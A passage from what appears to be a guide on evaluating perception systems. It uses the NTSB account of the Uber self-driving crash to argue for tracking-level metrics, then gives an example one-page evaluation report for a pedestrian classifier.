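The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, although those positions showed her moving across the road.

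A per-image test of whether the system detected something would have scored this sequence well. A test of the labels would have counted errors, but it would have given the same score if the same labels had appeared in an order with fewer changes. The changes mattered because the path predictor used the classifier's labels. The NTSB's account gives no confidences for the labels, so we cannot tell whether a confidence threshold would have helped.

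The system's braking limits determined how early it had to recognise the pedestrian. With braking limited to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds without braking. The system had been detecting her for roughly 3.5 seconds before that point, but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay out of concern about false alarms.

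During that second, the system relied on the human operator, who received no alert at its start and had been looking towards her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

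For each tracked object, an evaluator should therefore record how many times the label changed, the time and distance at which it became correct and stayed correct, and the error in the predicted path. A label that becomes stably correct only after the last moment for braking should count as a failure, even if it is correct in most frames.

### A one-page report

The example below fills in the template for A. It assumes that each crop comes from a separate encounter in daylight and that the evaluator fixed the cut in advance.

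| Entry | Example for A |
|---|---|
| System and version | Pedestrian classifier A, with no recalibration |
| Intended use | City streets in daylight |
| Test data | 1,000 crops: 200 pedestrians, 800 background |
| Independent units | 1,000 encounters; also give the number of drives and sites |
| Label checks | Number of labels reviewed and corrected, with results before and after |
| Decision rule | "Pedestrian" at 0.5 or above; accept labels with confidence of at least 0.9 |
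| Precision, recall, F1 | 0.90 each |
| Confident errors | 0 of 1,000; 95% upper limit 0.3% |
| Pedestrians confidently missed | 0 of 200; 95% upper limit 1.5% |
| Inputs sent to the fallback | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%); 95% interval 2.9% to 5.4% |
| Calibration | ECE 0.074 with ten equal-mass bins; Brier score 0.018; log loss 0.096 |
| Cost | 20 if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, at a stopping threshold of 0.091 |
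| Results by condition | Day only; no evidence for night, rain or unfamiliar objects |
| Detector and tracking results | Not tested; for a full system, add objects with no box, longest miss and label changes |
| Fallback | Slow down and take another picture; give the test results and the time needed |
| Required limit and its source | Confident-error rate below 0.1%, from the hazard analysis |
| Decision | Not accepted: at least 2,000 more independent crops needed, with no confident errors |
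| Retest when | The network, cut, camera, site or fallback changes |
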